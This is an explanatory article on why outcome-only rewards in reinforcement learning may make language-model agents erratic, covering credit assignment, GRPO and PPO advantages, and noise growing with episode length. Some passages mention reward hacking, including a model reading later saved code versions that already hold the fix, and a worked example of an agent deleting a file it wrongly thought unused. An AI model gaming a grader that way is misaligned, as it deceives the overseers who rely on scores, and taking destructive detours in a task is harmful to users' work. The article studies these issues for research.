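# How outcome-only rewards in reinforcement learning can make AI agents erratic or incoherent

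## Background: training on final results, and what erratic behaviour means

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the system to make behaviour like that in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those models have learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Many of these models now work as agents, which means they run commands, open files or click through websites, read the results, and continue until the task ends.

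With outcome-only reward, an agent gets a single score at the end of a task, based only on the result, instead of a score at every step. Training this way has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Researchers also suspect that it makes agents behave erratically, but people use "erratic" to mean several different things, and the case against outcome-only reward is stronger for some than for others.

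### A bug repaired in five turns

Suppose an agent has to fix a fault in an online shop's software that makes some invoices one cent too high. The agent works as follows.

1. It runs the shop's tests and sees that one of them fails.
2. It opens the file that prints invoices. The code there is sound.
3. It opens the file that computes tax and finds that the program rounds the tax on each item before adding the items up.
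4. It changes the code so that rounding happens once, at the end.
5. It runs the tests again, sees them pass, and hands in the change.

Each numbered line is a turn, in which the model reasons, acts, and receives the environment's response. The whole attempt, from the instruction to the final result, is an episode (many papers write "trajectory" or "rollout"). The text the model writes while thinking, before it acts or answers, is its reasoning trace. In the format that *SAPO* (2026) uses for household tasks in a text-based simulation, every response contains reasoning followed by a command, and only the command goes to the environment. Likewise, the shop's files change only through the invoice agent's commands, whatever it writes about tax and rounding.

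When the episode ends, a verifier checks whether the result is a success. Here the verifier is a program that runs a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. After turn 1, it might give a 40% chance to opening the printing file, 35% to opening the tax file, and the rest to other moves. The software that runs the agent picks one action at random according to these probabilities, so a second episode on the same bug can go differently. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as reshaping probabilities the model already has, by sampling attempts and shifting probability towards those that scored well.

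Real training is much like this, but longer. In an experiment in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026), the agent receives a code repository with failing tests and has up to 75 turns to read, edit and run code. The reward is the result of running a hidden test suite on the final version. Each model update uses eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, which gives 256 scores for as many as 19,200 turns.

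### The outcome-only case, stated exactly

Write hₜ for the history at turn t, meaning the instruction and everything the agent has done and seen so far. The agent draws its action aₜ from the policy π, given that history. Write rₜ for the reward at turn t and T for the last turn. Outcome-only reward then means:

rₜ = 0 for every t < T, and r_T is 0 or 1.

The total reward R for the episode is therefore r_T. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EPO*, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, both set up the problem this way. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same setup to individual tokens, the word-sized pieces in which a model writes. The last token of the episode receives the reward, and every earlier token receives zero.

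Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected reward, J = E[R]. (In practice, developers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.) When the reward is 0 or 1, J is the probability of success. A policy that fixes the invoice bug in 30 out of 100 episodes has an expected reward of 0.3, and nothing else about those episodes affects J. An agent that goes straight to the tax file and an agent that first opens every file in the shop both receive 1 if they fix the bug within the turn limit.

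An outcome-only reward can give partial credit. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) does this for the behaviour the task asked for, but its reward drops to zero if the agent breaks a test that passed before. The reward is still outcome-only because it depends only on the final state of the code.

The agent does get information as it works. The failing test in turn 1 enters the history and shapes what the agent does next, but it carries no score.

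Process feedback attaches a score or correction to individual turns or reasoning steps. If the agent had found the right file in turn 3 and then botched the edit in turn 4, a reviewer giving process feedback could mark turn 4 down and still credit turns 1 and 3. Outcome-only reward would give the whole episode 0. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a final score shows that an attempt failed but not where it went wrong. Working out how much each action contributed is called credit assignment, and outcome-only reward leaves all of it to the training algorithm.

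Process feedback has problems too, because it can be hard to judge a single step. In turn 2, the agent opened the printing file and found nothing, but the file was a reasonable place to look, and checking it ruled out one explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that what counts as the correct step in an interactive task depends on context, and that paying people to label steps is too expensive. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, could compute the exact value of every move in FrozenLake, a small grid game, but they judge that such precise supervision is rarely available for realistic agent tasks.

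### Why developers score the final result

The public turning point came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model and a paper on its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Barber and Denain, in a newsletter post for the research organisation Epoch AI, date the wave of such training from OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, but DeepSeek described its method in detail and made its models public.

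The purest case of training on final results in DeepSeek's account is an experimental model, R1-Zero. It received one reward for a correct final answer and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning said. During training, its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, although nobody had shown it worked examples of either.

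The simplest argument for this design is that it is cheaper, because nobody has to read the attempts if a program can check the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a related reason. Every training task had an automatic check, so the developers did not need to train a separate model to predict quality. Noise in that model's predictions could have drowned out the training signal.

Outcome rewards for software tasks can be slow and expensive to produce. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) classes the tests for repository-level repairs as an expensive check, but also the most faithful one. DeepSeek held back from large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took so long, and R1 could not use tools. R1's success is therefore evidence about long single answers, and only indirectly about agents that work over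 many turns. Barber and Denain, who drew on 18 people in the industry, report that tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. But once a task and its grader exist, the grader can score any number of attempts. The training in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) ran 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks in every batch, and scored them from compilation and test results without human labels.

A final result is also hard to dispute. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, whether to judge outcomes or steps, because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. A test suite leaves less room for it, but still some. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good training task. One gave the example of a model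 that looks up later saved versions of the code, which already contain the repair. The invoice agent would have scored 1 if it had done that. Another pointed out that many solutions can pass the same tests even though some are better engineered than others, a difference the score does not measure.

The remaining argument is that rewarding only final results leaves the model free to find its own methods. Developers usually begin by having a model imitate worked examples. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. The gain on AIME fits the hypothesis. But with this freedom, R1-Zero produced reasoning traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing partly to the bilingual text the underlying model had learned from, so the reward probably didn't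 cause it, but a reward for final answers didn't discourage it either. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly lowered performance.

By 2026 training against checkable results was standard practice. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to turn language models into reasoning models. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Barber and Denain say the environments for such training are central to how the leading companies train their models, and that demand is moving from mathematics towards coding and office work. It is harder to say how much of this training uses only the final result, because some graders are language models that score against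 a rubric and the market in training tasks remains largely closed to outsiders.

### Four kinds of disorder

An agent that always opens every file twice before making a correct repair is messy but perfectly reliable. If an agent instead makes the same tidy but wrong repair in every episode, its behaviour is consistent but useless. The terms "erratic" and "incoherent" blur the distinction between such cases, which matters here because outcome-only reward could cause one kind of disorder without causing another.

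The most natural argument against training on final results does not show that it makes agents more disorderly. The argument is that a disorderly success scores the same as an orderly one, so the reward does little to favour order, apart from the limit on turns. Only experiments can show whether disorder grows, and they differ for each kind of disorder.

One kind of erratic behaviour is inconsistency between runs. The invoice agent repairs the bug on Monday, but on Tuesday, with the same instruction and the same code, it edits the wrong file and fails. Anyone can measure this by repeating the task, and a later section does so with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between runs. The agent in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* succeeded in 50.5% of its attempts on a test set of 500 real software issues, but resolved 63.6% of the issues at least once in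 three tries, so it must have both succeeded and failed on at least roughly a fifth of them. These figures do not show that the reward caused the inconsistency, because the agent sampled its actions at random from the policy's probabilities and had also learned from a larger teacher model. A comparison with the same model before training would give evidence about the cause.

An agent's reasoning can also fail to match its situation or its action. In turn 4, the trace might name tax rounding as the cause while the command edits the printing file. Or the trace might consist of remarks about reading the code carefully and fixing the root cause, which would suit any bug. Success rates cannot reveal these mismatches because the verifier checks only the code. Somebody has to compare the trace with the history and the action, which takes judgement, so the evidence is more open to argument than a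 count of passes and failures.

Erratic behaviour can also mean disorder within an episode, such as loops, reversals and redundant actions. For example, the agent changes the rounding in turn 2, changes it back in turn 3, restores the change in turn 4 and submits it in turn 5, having learned nothing new in between. The lack of new information matters because undoing an edit after a failed test is good practice. Counting such moves requires a standard for what a sensible next move would have been, and few tasks provide one. Zhu and colleagues come closest by scoring single actions in FrozenLake and in a coding task where tests can grade every intermediate version. But they measure the quality of moves, and a poor move isn't necessarily a loop or a reversal.

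Collapse of the training run differs in that it happens over hundreds of updates, not within a single episode. The invoice agent's success rate might climb to 40%, then fall towards zero while the agent writes the same sentence at every turn. DeepSeek saw a milder, related problem in early trials with smaller models, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME.

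Evidence of collapse is the easiest to collect because developers log the reward throughout training, often together with entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. Xu and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm, to train agents on text-based tasks of thirty turns or more, and saw entropy swing sharply while the reward stagnated. They blame the combination of having no score before the end and using the same model weights for early and late turns. They kept the final score as the only reward but changed how the algorithm handles entropy, and average success on familiar kinds of task in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school-science tasks, rose from 38.4% to 96.8%. Outcome-only reward may well have contributed to the instability, but on this evidence it was not enough to cause it alone.

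## How one final score changes every turn

Several common training algorithms give every turn in an episode the same credit or blame and rely on many episodes to average out the errors this causes. Averaging corrects some errors, such as blaming a good turn because a later one went wrong. But it doesn't discourage turns that have no effect on the final result, which can include the detours and reversals that make an agent look erratic.

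### From a score to a change in the model

To update the model, the training software first runs the agent several times on the same task. The verifier scores each finished episode, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse than expected each episode did. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make tokens from episodes with a positive advantage more likely and those from episodes with a negative advantage less likely.

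The rule for adjusting the weights comes from calculus. Training should raise J, the expected reward, which is an average over all possible episodes weighted by their probabilities. Write P(τ) for the probability of an episode τ, and ∇ for the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so:

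∇J = E[ R · ∇ log P(τ) ]

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's part does not depend on the model's weights, so it drops out and leaves the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

E is the average over episodes that the current policy produces, R is the total reward, Σₜ is a sum over turns, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the policy's probability for the action at turn t. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The action includes the reasoning trace, and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The same R therefore multiplies the gradient for every token the model wrote in the episode.

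An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so a standard refinement replaces R at turn t with the reward still to come, Gₜ = rₜ + … + r_T. This leaves the average update unchanged and usually makes individual updates less noisy. Suppose the developers of the invoice agent gave it half a point for opening the tax file in turn 3 and half a point for passing the tests in turn 5. Turns 1 to 3 would then get a weight of 1, and turns 4 and 5 a weight of 0.5. With outcome-only reward, every rₜ before the last is zero, so Gₜ = R at every turn and all five turns still get a weight of 1.

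Some developers also discount delayed rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each turn of delay. The first of five turns then gets γ⁴ times the final score. The discount depends only on the turn's position, not on what the agent did in it. Wang and colleagues set γ to 1 in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, which removes the discount.

With scores of 0 and 1, the formula so far learns only from successes, because a failure multiplies everything by zero. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected score. This does not change the average update. A policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so pushes of equal strength on all its choices, weighted by how often it makes them, cancel out. Subtracting the baseline gives the advantage Aₜ, and the formula becomes:

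∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The remaining problem is to estimate Aₜ.

### Four attempts at the same bug

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimates the advantage by comparing several episodes of the same task. DeepSeek introduced it for its DeepSeek-Math model, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts, to make training cheaper than with PPO, which needs a second model to estimate advantages. For a group of G episodes with scores R₁ to R_G, the advantage of episode i is:

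Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Here mean is the average score in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically are from that average. The formula doesn't depend on t, so every token of every turn in episode i gets the same Aᵢ.

Suppose the invoice agent attempts its bug four times.

| Episode | What the agent did | Score | Advantage of every turn |
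|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ran the tests, read the printing file, read the tax file, fixed the rounding, ran the tests again and handed in the change | 1 | +1 |
| B | Ran the tests, deleted the printing file in the belief that it was an unused copy, read the tax file, restored the printing file, fixed the rounding, ran the tests again and handed in the change | 1 | +1 |
| C | Took the same first four turns as A, then made a second edit that broke another calculation, and handed in the result | 0 | −1 |
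| D | Ran the tests, read the printing file, changed sound code in it and handed in the result | 0 | −1 |

The mean score is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. (This divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of episodes. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention. Dividing by one less than the number of episodes would give about +0.87 and −0.87.)

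In episode B, the agent deleted the wrong file at turn 2 and restored it at turn 4. The update makes both actions more likely, but only restoring the file deserves credit, because it was the right thing to do once the file was gone. In episode C, only turn 5 was a mistake, but the update also makes the four good turns before it less likely.

Episode A partly undoes the damage from episode C. The two episodes share their first four turns, so if the model wrote the same text both times, the +1 and the −1 on those turns would cancel. Only the update at turn 5 would remain, and it favours running the tests over making the second edit. In practice, a model words its reasoning differently each time, so the histories diverge almost immediately. The cancellation is then only approximate, because it depends on similar texts having similar effects on the weights.

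A successful episode gets a larger advantage when success is rare. If one episode in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. More generally, if a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A lone success in a group of 64 gets about +7.9.

If episode B were the only success in eight, the update would reinforce the deletion at turn 2 with a strength of 2.65. If the failures contained no similar deletion, their small penalties would fall on other actions and would not offset it. Reinforcing a rare success strongly can be useful, because it may be the only evidence of how to solve the task, but a lucky success is reinforced as strongly as a skilful one. If all the episodes in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group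 has no effect on training, however different the episodes were.

GRPO usually limits how far one batch can move the policy with clipping, a method taken from PPO. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its old one, and once that ratio has moved far enough in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no gain. With a limit of 20%, for example, there is no gain from raising a token's probability from 40% to more than 48%. Clipping makes the update on the deletion safer, but it does not shift the credit to a better turn. *OR Else* treats the advantage estimate and the rule for limiting updates as separate design choices, and replaces only the rule in its experiments.

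### What averaging gets right

Equal credit looks arbitrary in a single episode, but it is much more sensible on average. Let Q(h, a) be the agent's chance of success if it takes action a after history h and then carries on with its current policy. Let V(h) be its chance of success before it chooses an action. The true advantage of the action, in the notation that Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, uses to survey the subject, is:

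A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Averaged over everything that might happen after h, the policy gradient's contribution at that point is:

Σₐ π(a | h) · [Q(h, a) − V(h)] · ∇ log π(a | h)

The sum runs over all available actions. Each action is now weighted by its own effect on the chance of success, even though each episode gave the same number to all its turns. Suppose the agent succeeds 65% of the time after opening the tax file at turn 2, and 45% of the time after opening the printing file. Some episodes in which it opens the tax file will still fail because of a later mistake, and training will wrongly penalise turn 2 in those episodes. But over enough episodes the successes outweigh these failures, and the agent becomes more likely to open the tax file.

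This works because the agent picks its actions at random, as in a randomised trial. Zhang lists two conditions for inferring an action's effect from recorded episodes. Nothing outside the recorded history may influence both the choice of action and the result, and every action being compared must have some chance of being chosen. The first condition holds because the sampling software draws each action from probabilities that depend only on the history. The second holds only for actions the policy sometimes takes, so if the agent never goes straight to the tax file, it cannot learn from training that doing so would help.

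Averaging requires more episodes as the episodes get longer, because additional turns add noise to the same score. Zhang calls giving every turn equal credit a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter episodes. In one software-engineering setup he cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and a method such as GRPO would assign one number to the whole episode.

One of two ways GRPO departs from the plain policy gradient is that it divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each task counts. If the agent solves a task with probability p, this multiplies the task's average update by roughly 1/√(p(1 − p)) when groups are large. The factor is 2 for a task the agent solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time. The average update for any single task still points towards more success, but the balance between tasks changes.

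The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias towards questions where most attempts are right or most are wrong. It discusses a proposal to drop the division, but notes that this would give less weight to questions that only a few attempts answer correctly, which may be valuable to learn from. Neither choice separates good turns from bad ones within an episode.

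The other departure is more directly relevant to erratic behaviour. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO to whole multi-turn episodes and, as in the original method, divides each episode's contribution by its number of tokens. If two failures both have an advantage of −1, one of 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.001 per token and one of 4,000 tokens gets 0.00025. A failure that wanders therefore gets a weaker correction per token than one that ends quickly. Among successes the bias favours short episodes, which get a stronger push per token than long ones. *OR Else* reports that a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a bias in the standard method that can favour longer responses. These biases come from how GRPO averages over tokens, so a developer can remove them and keep the outcome-only reward.

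### Turns that make no difference

If an action leaves the chance of success unchanged, then Q(h, a) = V(h) and its term in the formula for the average update is zero, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it. The action can still become rarer if the policy has a better alternative and training makes that alternative more likely. But if all the available actions lead to success equally often, the expected update is zero for all of them, and outcome-only reward cannot correct the choice between them.

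Reading the printing file before the tax file is an action of this kind if the agent has turns to spare. Deleting a file is another if the agent always notices and restores it, though a person reviewing the work would still object.

Probabilities can change even when the expected update is zero. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates credit with a small maze in which the agent has two options at every step, but only its first choice determines whether it gets the reward. Suppose an agent in this maze has made the right first choice and now picks option x or option y with equal probability. It will succeed either way, so training reinforces whichever it picks. If it happens to pick x in three of the next four successes, x becomes more likely.

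Nothing then pushes the probabilities back to even. A language model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Picking x raises its raw score in proportion to 1 − π(x), where π(x) is the probability of x, and picking y lowers the raw score of x in proportion to π(x). If x has reached 60%, the average rise is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the average fall is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The two cancel, as they did at 50%, so the policy stays at 60% until chance moves it again, in either direction.

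Chance can also create a lasting preference. Wang and colleagues prove in *Harnessing Uncertainty* that the average squared size of the push on the raw scores is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 0.5 for two options at 50% each, and about 0.02 at 99% and 1%. They argue that the large pushes at uncertain steps can add noise and destabilise training, while the policy learns slowly from confident, correct steps. When a choice does not affect the result, luck therefore has the most influence while the policy is undecided. Once luck has led the policy to strongly favour one option, later updates are too small to reverse this quickly, and the agent rarely tries the alternative.

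Other pressures also act on such choices. A detour uses up a turn, which matters if the agent is close to its limit. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model pulls the probabilities back towards that model's habits, though these may include the detour. Few detours have exactly zero effect, either. Suppose deleting and restoring a file lowers the chance of success from 50% to 49%, because the restoration occasionally fails. On average, updates will then make the deletion less likely, but the signal is tiny. Between 20,000 episodes with the deletion and 20,000 without it, the expected gap in success rate would be only about twice the sampling error, and a single update in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* used 256 episodes in total.

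The argument therefore supports only the claim that outcome-only reward can leave a pointless habit in place or entrench one by accident, not that it makes agents erratic. If an agent starts out equally likely to choose either option, chance is just as likely to entrench the tidy one. An agent with an entrenched habit repeats it from run to run, so its behaviour on that choice becomes more consistent, even if an observer finds it strange.

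### Predicting the result partway through

The difficulty predates language models. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky was discussing tasks such as playing chess and writing a computer program. He considered giving each of a million decisions one-millionth of the credit, but thought this could work only if the decisions were largely independent of one another. GRPO's equal advantages are close to that scheme, although averaged over repeated samples they still reflect differences between actions.

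Sutton's dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), studied how to find out which of many successive actions mattered. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) described a way to learn from the difference between successive predictions, whereas conventional methods waited to compare each prediction with the final outcome. If the predicted chance of success drops right after a move, the algorithm can attribute the drop to that move before the final outcome is known.

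A value model applies this idea to agents. It is a second model, also called a critic, that estimates V(h), the chance of success from a given point in an episode. The advantage of a turn is then the change in the estimate:

Aₜ = V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

For the last turn, the actual result R replaces V(hₜ₊₁). Suppose a value model makes the following predictions for episode B, in which the agent deletes a file and later succeeds.

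| Turn | Action | Predicted chance before | Predicted chance after | Advantage from value model | Advantage from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Deletes the printing file | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | +1 |
| 3 | Reads the tax file | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +1 |
| 4 | Restores the printing file | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 | +1 |
| 5 | Fixes the rounding | 0.65 | 0.95 | +0.30 | +1 |
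| 6 | Runs the tests and hands in the change | 0.95 | 1 (actual result) | +0.05 | +1 |

Training now discourages the deletion and still encourages the restoration, even though the only reward arrived at the end. The advantages add up to 0.50, which is the result minus the first prediction. In episode C, the prediction might have risen to 0.95 after the correct edit in turn 4. The second edit, which ruined the result, would then get an advantage of −0.95, while the advantages of the four turns before it would total 0.45.

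A value model spreads the final score more accurately over the turns, but it does not penalize harmless detours that the score doesn't penalize. If deleting and restoring a file left the chance of success at 0.50 throughout, a perfect value model would give both actions an advantage of zero. Luck would then reinforce the habit less easily, but training still wouldn't discourage it.

The value model also has to be accurate, which is hard with one score per episode. When it learns from episode B, all six histories are labeled a success, including the one just after the deletion. To learn that the deletion did harm, it needs similar histories that ended in failure. The values it has to predict also change during training, because the chance of success from any point depends on the current policy. Wang and colleagues note in *Harnessing Uncertainty* that value estimates are hard to learn for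 complex tasks with long responses, and that the value model is often about as large as the policy, so it adds heavily to the memory and computation needed.

PPO therefore often blends the value model's predictions with the real result. If it relies as much as possible on the predictions, a turn's credit is the change in prediction, as in the table. If it relies entirely on the result, the credit is R − V(hₜ), the final result minus the prediction before that turn. The deletion in episode B would then get 1 − 0.50 = +0.50, and training would again encourage it in that episode. Giving the result more weight reduces the effect of the value model's mistakes but brings back the noise of everything that happened later.

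In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a value model, with GRPO, which does not, on four tasks. They trained small models on episodes of up to five turns. Each batch included 16 attempts from each of eight starting points. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Bandit, a one-turn gambling task, PPO performed better and stayed stable longer, but training eventually collapsed with both methods. GRPO was more stable in FrozenLake, where moves have partly random results. The researchers suggest that this randomness made the value of a position hard to estimate. Both methods worked on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

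This fits the researchers' view that a value model helps when its predictions are good and can hurt when they are not, though they call this explanation only likely. In Bandit, PPO may have done better because the value model gave a steadier signal across the tokens of a single response. Better credit for individual turns cannot explain the advantage there, because each episode has only one turn.

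## Why the signal weakens as episodes get longer

The agents in *RAGEN* took at most five turns, whereas those in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* could take 75. In a longer episode, the final score is a weaker guide to which turns helped. Every extra turn adds noise to the update, later mistakes mask the effect of earlier choices, and success can become so rare that nearly all attempts get the same score. Developers can compensate by running more episodes, but the number needed depends heavily on the task and, in some constructed cases, is too large to be feasible.

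### Noise from turns that decide nothing

An episode of T turns with advantage A contributes this to the update:

g = A · (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T), where uₜ = ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Each uₜ is a push on the model's weights that would make the action at turn t more likely. The push averages to zero over the actions the agent might have picked, so pushes at different turns are uncorrelated. As in a random walk, the average squared length of their sum is therefore Tσ², where T is the number of turns and σ² is the average squared length of one push. When half the group succeeds, A is +1 or −1, so multiplying by A can reverse the sum but doesn't change its length.

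Now suppose that only one turn affects the result, such as the invoice agent's choice of which file to edit. The other turns contribute zero on average, as the previous section showed, so the average of g comes from that one turn. Call its length m. It stays the same however many other turns surround it. The variance of g is Tσ² − m², which is close to Tσ² in a long episode. Averaging over B episodes divides the variance by B, so:

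signal / noise ≈ (m / σ) · √(B / T)

If episodes become ten times longer, training needs ten times as many of them to keep this ratio. Each one also takes about ten times as long to run, so the total running time grows roughly a hundredfold.

The noise builds up because the model uses the same weights at every turn. With separate weights for each turn, randomness at turn 30 would add noise only to what the model learned about turn 30. Dividing each episode's update by its length doesn't help, because that shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

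The formula assumes that the extra turns don't affect the result, that the agent's actions in those turns are as varied as elsewhere, that the decisive turn matters as much as before, and that the success rate stays the same. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker result with fewer conditions in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the average squared push at any step is at most C, the variance is at most C times the number of steps. This is an upper bound, so the true variance may grow more slowly.

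*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls a turn critical if the choice of action changes the odds of the possible final scores, and routine if it doesn't. In a coding task, choosing which file to patch is critical, while running the whole test suite instead of the one failing test is usually routine. When routine turns are added to a task and the critical ones are held fixed, the variance of a GRPO-style update grows in proportion to the number of turns. A perfect value model would give every routine turn an advantage of exactly zero, so those turns would add no noise. An update using that model would therefore have a higher signal-to-noise ratio than GRPO's, by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ, the decision density, is the share of turns that are critical.

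If two of the invoice agent's five turns are critical, ρ is 0.4. If the same repair takes 50 turns and only two are critical, ρ is 0.04, and the advantage of a perfect value model grows by a factor of about 3.2. But in a 50-turn task with 40 critical turns, most turns carry some signal, and Pernot and Retault expect GRPO to remain competitive. On this account, longer episodes weaken the signal when the added turns are mostly routine.

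Their proof also requires that scores within a group differ and that the policy keeps varying its routine actions. Policies often become nearly deterministic late in training, and routine turns then add less noise than the formula predicts. Pernot and Retault tested the formula in a small artificial environment where they could set the decision density exactly. The formula accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the measured ratio over a fifty-fold range of densities. They built the environment to meet their assumptions, so the result confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence of how closely real agents follow it.

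Other analyses agree on the mechanism but differ on how general it is. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) also compares the sum to a random walk, and links high variance to sudden surges in update size and eventually to collapse of the training run. *SocialRL* (2026), which studies conversational agents, finds that under its conditions the variance grows with the number of turns for both PPO and GRPO, while the relative gap between them can grow, shrink or stay the same. Zhang warns against any universal multiplier based on length, because the variance also depends on the baseline, how the pushes at different turns relate to one another, and which episodes the policy tends to produce.

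Part of the noise comes from learning through randomly chosen actions. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trains agents with evolution strategies, which randomly change the weights and favour the changes that score well. This removes that source of noise, because the update has no sum over turns. Long tasks can still be harder for this method, because their scores may distinguish less clearly between good and bad changes.

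### Measurements of the noise

Wei and colleagues measured gradient noise in two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. The policies were small networks, not language models. The researchers set episodes to 5, 25 or 200 actions. Instead of rewarding each step as usual, they gave the policy a single score at the end of the episode, which was the rescaled average of the step-by-step rewards.

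They report a noise scale, ν, which is the variance of a one-episode update divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B episodes, they approximate how closely the update points in the ideal direction by:

expected cosine similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The constant c is the similarity with unlimited episodes, and it equals 1 for a method that is correct on average. If c is 1, ν is 1,000 for a short task, and training uses 256 episodes per batch, the similarity is about 0.45, which is an angle of about 63 degrees. If a longer task raises ν to 10,000, the similarity falls to about 0.16, or 81 degrees, and the update is almost perpendicular to the direction that would raise the success rate fastest.

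In both control tasks, the noise scale was higher for longer episodes. Unlike in the derivation above, the signal also grew with length, so the noise must have grown faster.

The same study ran more than 1,200 training runs to find how large a batch GRPO needs to match PPO. In the pendulum task, GRPO outperformed a version of PPO that relied moderately on its value model at every batch size when episodes had 5 actions. With 25-action episodes, GRPO needed about 1,000 episodes per batch to outperform PPO, and with 200-action episodes it only matched PPO, at about 65,000. In the running task, GRPO outperformed the same version of PPO from 16 episodes per batch with 5-action episodes, matched it at about 16,000 with 25-action episodes, and was still behind at 65,000 with 200-action episodes. However, against the version of PPO that relied most on its value model, GRPO needed only 256 episodes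 per batch to match it in the 200-action running task.

These batch sizes rise much faster than episode length. However, the crossing point depends on the accuracy of PPO's value model as well as on noise, and the researchers gave that model information hidden from the policy.

They also trained language models. On single-turn math problems, GRPO matched or overtook PPO at batch sizes between 256 and about 1,000 episodes. On computer terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, GRPO matched PPO only at about 2,000 episodes per batch, the largest size they tried. This fits the noise argument's prediction, but the two experiments differed in model and task as well as episode length, and each terminal setting had only one training run.

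### How many episodes reveal a detour

The effect of a single habit on the score can be hard to detect even without noise from other turns. Suppose a detour, such as deleting and restoring the printing file, cuts the invoice agent's success rate from 60% to 50%. To detect this from scores alone, a statistician could compare n episodes with the detour and n without it. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

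√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = 0.7 / √n

It takes 196 episodes of each kind, or about 400 in total, for a gap of 10 percentage points to equal two standard errors. Even then, the gap in the sample will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. By contrast, a person reading the transcript could spot the deletion in one episode.

If the agent takes the detour in only 5% of episodes, the comparison needs about 2,100 episodes, about 105 of them with the detour. At the batch size used in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, 2,100 episodes is about eight updates.

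Training adjusts the weights slightly after every batch, without first testing for statistical significance, and many small, noisy updates can add up to the right change. The calculation estimates how much evidence must accumulate before the updates reliably favour the direct route.

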